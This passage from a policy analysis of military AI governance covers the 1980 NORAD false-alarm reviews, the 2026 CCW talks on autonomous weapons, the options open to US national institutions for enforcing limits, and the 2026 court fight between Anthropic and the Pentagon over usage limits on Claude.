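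The outside reviewers disagreed about how serious the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) states that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be right, since a false alert can alarm Moscow without leading Washington to launch. The senators also asked whether officers distracted by false data would have recognised a real attack that followed it. The repairs to the chip and the messages did not resolve that question.

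They also disagreed about the remedy. The senators wanted to exempt warning computers from the normal purchasing rules, which they blamed for delays and obsolete equipment. GAO found no link between those rules and the failures. It attributed the programme's delays to divided management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work. Having more than one independent review was useful because, if GAO was right, the senators' explanation would have led Congress to change rules that were not the problem.

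*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that the surviving accounts differ on some details. The senators wrote that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June while looking for it, whereas Brown attributed that day's error to a failure of the first repair. Both accounts may be true. Brown also told Carter that the suspected chip would not fail again in tests, so the explanation of even this well-studied case is partly inference.

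### Whether reviewers can be independent

Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". He wanted little publicity because he worried about how the Soviet Union would see the failures. The press still reported the November alarm, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". A factual account of the fault might have reassured him more. Hart and Goldwater handled the need for secrecy by writing a classified report and a public one, an approach that would also suit most failures of military AI.

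Pressure from commanders affects what investigators can find as well as what they publish. The House committee that commissioned GAO's review asked it not to seek the Pentagon's official comments, so officials had less chance to soften or delay the report. GAO's judgement was independent, but it still drew heavily on documents and official statements from NORAD, the organisation under review. Having someone outside the chain of command keep a copy of the logs would reduce this problem, because a commander could not decide afterwards which entries to hand over.

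Suppliers are difficult to exclude from a review because they know their products best. Honeywell and Ford Aerospace had an interest in the outcome, but their engineers could find faults that a senator's staff could not. Today the company that trained a model may be the only one able to examine it properly, and it will treat the weights and training data as trade secrets. The buyer should settle this before the purchase. A contract could give security-cleared reviewers access to the model and require the company to keep every version the forces have used. If the company replaces a version after an incident without keeping a copy, nobody can rerun the decision.

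People also tell investigators less when an honest answer could end their careers. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally conducts a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose findings it can release. The same division would suit AI incidents. An operator could admit to safety investigators that she approved targets without looking, while the public inquiry established responsibility from other evidence. A repository of near misses needs similar protection. Heise's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that participants at a 2026 summit on military AI hoped states might at least agree on an international database of incidents. Governments would probably submit very little to it if every entry were treated as an accusation.

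### Reviews and the next crisis

The alert of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes. Hart and Goldwater reported four months later, and GAO after 11 months. No review could have helped the officers during the alert, but earlier reviews could have given them a better system. GAO had recommended central management and new computers in 1978. It found that those recommendations brought no effective action and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm. Better management might not have prevented the chip failure, but it might have led someone to ask why a routine test message looked like a nuclear attack.

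Review improved the response somewhat. NORAD sent up fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that NORAD had learned something. But the separate test centre protected NORAD only against the kind of error that had already happened. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape and neglecting deeper weaknesses in how they had designed the command system.

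Before a crisis, reviewers can look for faults that have not yet caused an alarm. For example, they could feed old false alarms into new warning software, or deliberately corrupt a message to see whether anyone notices. They can refuse approval until the developers fix the faults they find. After a crisis, they can correct a false explanation, show a rival the evidence and identify which other systems share the fault.

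These findings are of little use if nobody acts on them. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that NORAD had addressed the known problems but false events continued. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the system's modernisation, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. For military AI, a stronger rule would make approval lapse on a fixed date unless the system's owner showed it had carried out the reviewers' recommendations. Commanders would ask for extensions in wartime and would probably get them, but a named official would have to sign each one.

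## Which institutions could enforce the limits

A reviewer can recommend that a system stay switched off, but someone else has to enforce the recommendation. To enforce a limit on an armed force, an institution must be able to obtain information about what the force is doing, forbid certain actions, punish whoever takes them anyway, and act in time to make a difference. International bodies, national institutions and software suppliers each have some of these powers. Only military commanders have all four, but the limits exist partly to restrain them.

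### The consensus rule in Geneva

States discuss rules on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols on particular weapons to the convention. They have adopted five, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The most recent, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Even if each of the 128 states had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would have about a 28 percent chance of passing (0.99^128). The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main weapons producers in the negotiations. Under majority voting, the other parties could outvote Russia and the United States, but neither would have to sign the resulting treaty.

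In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations by September 2026. That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards treaty talks.

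The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was next meant to open those talks. Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal shrank in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty but gives the successive wordings in detail.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
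3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. Overnight, supporters of a treaty accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
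6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, Jurist reports. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026).

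Even if everyone agreed on a binding protocol at the end of 2028, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, a process that took three years for the 2003 protocol.

### What the governments want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relies on The Guardian. Supporters argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind, and that technology will overtake slow talks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to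 Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026), almost the same words that later disappeared from the draft.

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. American delegates have argued for years that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that automation can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. On this view, a ban written now could outlaw systems that would save lives. The argument is reasonable for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a tank and ignore a bus, but it is not a reason to reject a treaty that permits those weapons and prohibits others.

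Russia also considers existing law sufficient and says that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings in November. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It did not join the United States and Russia in voting against negotiations in October 2026. Its narrow definition of an autonomous weapon would let it support a treaty in principle with little effect on its own programmes.

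European states disagree among themselves. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven, and Norway called for a strong mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations". Since 2022 France and Germany have promoted a two-part approach that would outlaw weapons unable to comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. In 2023 Britain and Poland joined the United States in proposing draft articles based on existing law. A government that expects to fight Russia has reason to be cautious, because a treaty that Moscow rejected would restrict only one side.

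### Votes, vetoes and voluntary summits

The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions, such as 80/23 on nuclear command, are only recommendations. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, Russia used the CCW's consensus rule to block the negotiations, and the Assembly could not overrule it.

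The General Assembly can still help states that want to take negotiations outside the CCW. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote less than a week later. Governments also negotiated the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after talks within it disappointed them.

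The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated by willing states could establish a standard and discourage some companies and smaller armies, but it would have little direct effect on an encounter between American and Chinese drones.

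The UN Security Council has much stronger legal powers. It can order inspections, impose sanctions and authorise force, and its decisions can bind every UN member. But each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and all five have nuclear weapons. On 25 February 2022, the day after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw. The Council therefore cannot enforce a limit against the five permanent members, the states whose automated systems matter most.

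The UN Security Council might do more about armed groups, which all five permanent members have reason to fear. In 2004 the Council required every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. It could impose a similar duty for autonomous weapons without first settling how armies may use them.

Governments have also held voluntary summits on responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at the first one, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Officials can compare their practices at these meetings, but nobody checks whether the signatories keep their promises.

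### What national institutions can do

International rules mostly reach soldiers through national law. For example, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines has no inspectors and requires each state to punish people under its jurisdiction who break it.

A legislature can summon officials, demand reports, prohibit an activity and refuse to pay for it. In 1973 the US Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina from 15 August, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Congress had enforced a limit in wartime, but the law gave the president about six weeks' notice. The War Powers Resolution of the same year normally requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. It also requires a report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but a nuclear exchange or a flash war would be over before that report was due.

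The main US statute on AI and nuclear decisions is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It sets a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section includes no penalty and does not expressly cover software that assesses whether an attack is under way. A separate law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its senior review of autonomous weapons, but does not give Congress the right to block the waiver.

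Several proposals would go further. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or conduct mass surveillance within the United States, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require records and methods of termination, and Senator Mark Kelly's provision would preserve human authority over lethal force. The drafts would turn parts of current Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite alone, into law that only Congress can repeal.

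The German parliament must approve armed missions abroad, and its budget committee examines defence purchases above €25 million, so the committee can attach conditions before the military buys a system. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In China, no legislature or court can realistically overrule the party commission that commands the armed forces.

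Courts can order a government to disclose documents, stop an unlawful practice and pay damages. But they can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and American judges rarely review military operations. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that courts could not decide whether the strike had been justified. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes, but the United States, Russia and China are not members. Its prosecutors also usually have to prove intent, so they could seldom convict a programmer for a careless mistake.

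An inspector general investigates a government department from within and reports to both the department's head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand internal records and examine classified systems, which gives the office better access than any court or foreign inspector. It can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but it can't order a commander to switch a system off. The defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials.

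Commanders see the system at work, can stop it at once, and can remove or discipline a subordinate officer who ignores a limit. They are poor at enforcing limits against themselves or their own superiors. A general who needs 1,000 targets by morning has a strong motive not to enforce a five-minute minimum for each check, and nobody below the general can impose one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

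In 2026 the AI supplier Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on military use of its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had begun using Claude in 2024. The terms for Pentagon work allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

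In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

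Another quarrel that winter began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a mission abroad. Media reports identified the mission as the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the question raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

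On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

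Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court soon suspended the measures it was reviewing, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The courts also reached opposite outcomes in their final rulings, on 27 August and 25 September. The table draws on the California order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals judges at length.

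| Question | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A procurement law about an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | A broader 2018 law about "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a risk under it? | No, because the government showed no real reason to expect sabotage | Yes, because the company shapes how Claude works, whatever its motives |
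| Did the government punish protected speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Any error did no harm, because the company answered later |
| Result | The designation and the wider ban were unlawful | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The rulings conflict more on the government's motive than on the definition of a risk. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, argued that the broader law also required deception or subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

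On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending on 20 November, and no decision has come to light since. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

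### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

Supporters of a right to refuse argue that a developer has tested its model more than anyone else and may know that it fails at a task the buyer wants. In their view, an engineering company that thinks its bridge can't carry tanks should be free to say so and decline the contract, and a developer should have the same freedom. They add that "all lawful uses" is a weak assurance if the law permits a practice only because nobody foresaw the technology.

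The argument against letting suppliers set the limits rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's board. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an army might fight one campaign under several sets of terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

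The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The California court found that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked. They disagree about limits that still apply after a sale, and about whether the government may punish a company for insisting on them.

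A limit that both sides know before they sign is much easier to defend than one that requires a decision during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms. If Michael's account is right, though, the call requirement was the weakest part of Anthropic's proposal, because a ship's captain can't telephone a company while a missile approaches. The parties could have written the exceptions into the contract, for instance for defence against incoming missiles, so that no call was needed.

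A supplier's refusal also has limited practical effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. One company's limit may last only until the government finds a substitute. It would last longer if all the leading developers adopted it, but competition law might prevent that, and the public would have even less say. In a democracy, a statute is a better place for the two limits. A supplier's refusal is most useful before the legislature has acted, because it opens a hidden contract term to public debate.

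Suppliers influence later versions of their software. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". A company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use and could reject it, so such a change takes months to have an effect and both sides can anticipate it.

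### Whether anyone outside can act in a crisis

Critics claim that no outside body can enforce a limit once a crisis has begun, and they are right about crises that last minutes. The missile-warning timetable leaves a president at most 14 minutes for judgement, and no court or council can meet in that time. In the Anthropic litigation, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to answer an emergency request and 200 days to decide the case, both fast by its standards.

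Courts may also hold back because of a crisis. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, saying it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court acted more quickly, but its case was about contracts and speech, and nobody had asked it to stop a strike.

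The claim is weaker for crises that last weeks. During the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, the acting UN Secretary-General, U Thant, passed proposals between Washington and Moscow. He could not forbid or punish anything, but he suggested steps that both leaders could accept without appearing to yield to each other. Congress's 1973 decision shows that a legislature with enough time and votes can even end a bombing campaign.

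Defenders of outside enforcement reply that most enforcement should happen before a crisis, through procurement, training and liability. The history of nuclear locks supports them on procurement. Members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in 1960, and their pressure helped bring about Kennedy's coded locks on nuclear weapons. Congress did not have to intervene in later crises, because the locks were already in place.

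Even a built-in limit needs someone to check it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that a lock could not delay a launch. The air force disputed this. If Blair was right, a safeguard the president believed in did nothing for years because the people who ran it disliked it.

A buyer can also use procurement to remove limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term did this, and the Pentagon's monthly waiver board can do the same. Procurement is therefore a strong tool for whoever controls it, which in the United States is mainly the Pentagon. Congress can take back some control by making funding conditional on a safeguard, such as a recall procedure that has passed a test under jamming.

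Training directly affects the people who will make the decisions, and a crew that has practised holding fire is more likely to do so under stress. But commanders decide what their troops rehearse. An outside body can require a unit to be certified before it uses a system and can send observers to its exercises, but it cannot easily tell whether a commander has since taught the crew to ignore the limits.

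Liability is the weakest of the three in the United States. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law protects the government from claims over combat, and the court extended that protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, but it admitted no legal responsibility.

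Protection from liability can remove a supplier's financial incentive to build a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build, and leaving it out creates a 5 percent chance of an accident with damages of $400 million. If the supplier always had to pay the damages, leaving the safeguard out would cost it $20 million on average, so it would build the safeguard. If courts made it pay in only one case out of ten, the average would fall to $2 million, and the supplier would save money by leaving the safeguard out. A buyer could solve this without a court by withholding $15 million until the safeguard passed a test.

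The reply to the critics therefore succeeds for limits that engineers can build in and inspectors can test, such as a lock, a timer or a required second key. It is much weaker for limits that depend on judgement, such as a duty to look properly at each target. Procurement rules also cannot stop a president who wants to cross a line and has the legal authority to do so. Only Congress can change the rules for that case in advance, by requiring a second person's consent.

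The table compares how each institution could enforce a limit on a major military power. The entries for national bodies describe the United States.

| Institution | Obtain information | Forbid | Punish | Act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Only what states volunteer | Yes, if no party objects, and only for states that accept the protocol | No | No, it takes years |
| General Assembly | Can request reports | No, it recommends | Only by public criticism | Can meet within a day, but cannot compel anyone |
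| Security Council | Can order inspections | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes | Sanctions or force, with the same exception | Within hours or days, if nobody vetoes |
| Summits on military AI | Only what states volunteer | No | No | No |
| Congress | Hearings, subpoenas and required reports | Yes, by statute or by refusing money | Can cut budgets and impeach officials | Rarely, it usually takes weeks or months |
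| Courts | Can order disclosure in a case | Yes, but they seldom review combat | Yes, though rarely for combat | Weeks at best |
| Inspector general | Good access, unless the defence secretary blocks it | No | Can only refer suspected crimes | No, inquiries take months |
| Commanders | The best access of all | Yes, for subordinates | Yes, for subordinates | Yes, within seconds if the link works |
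| Software supplier | Little after delivery | By contract, or by training the next version | Can stop selling or sue | Not once the model runs on military networks |
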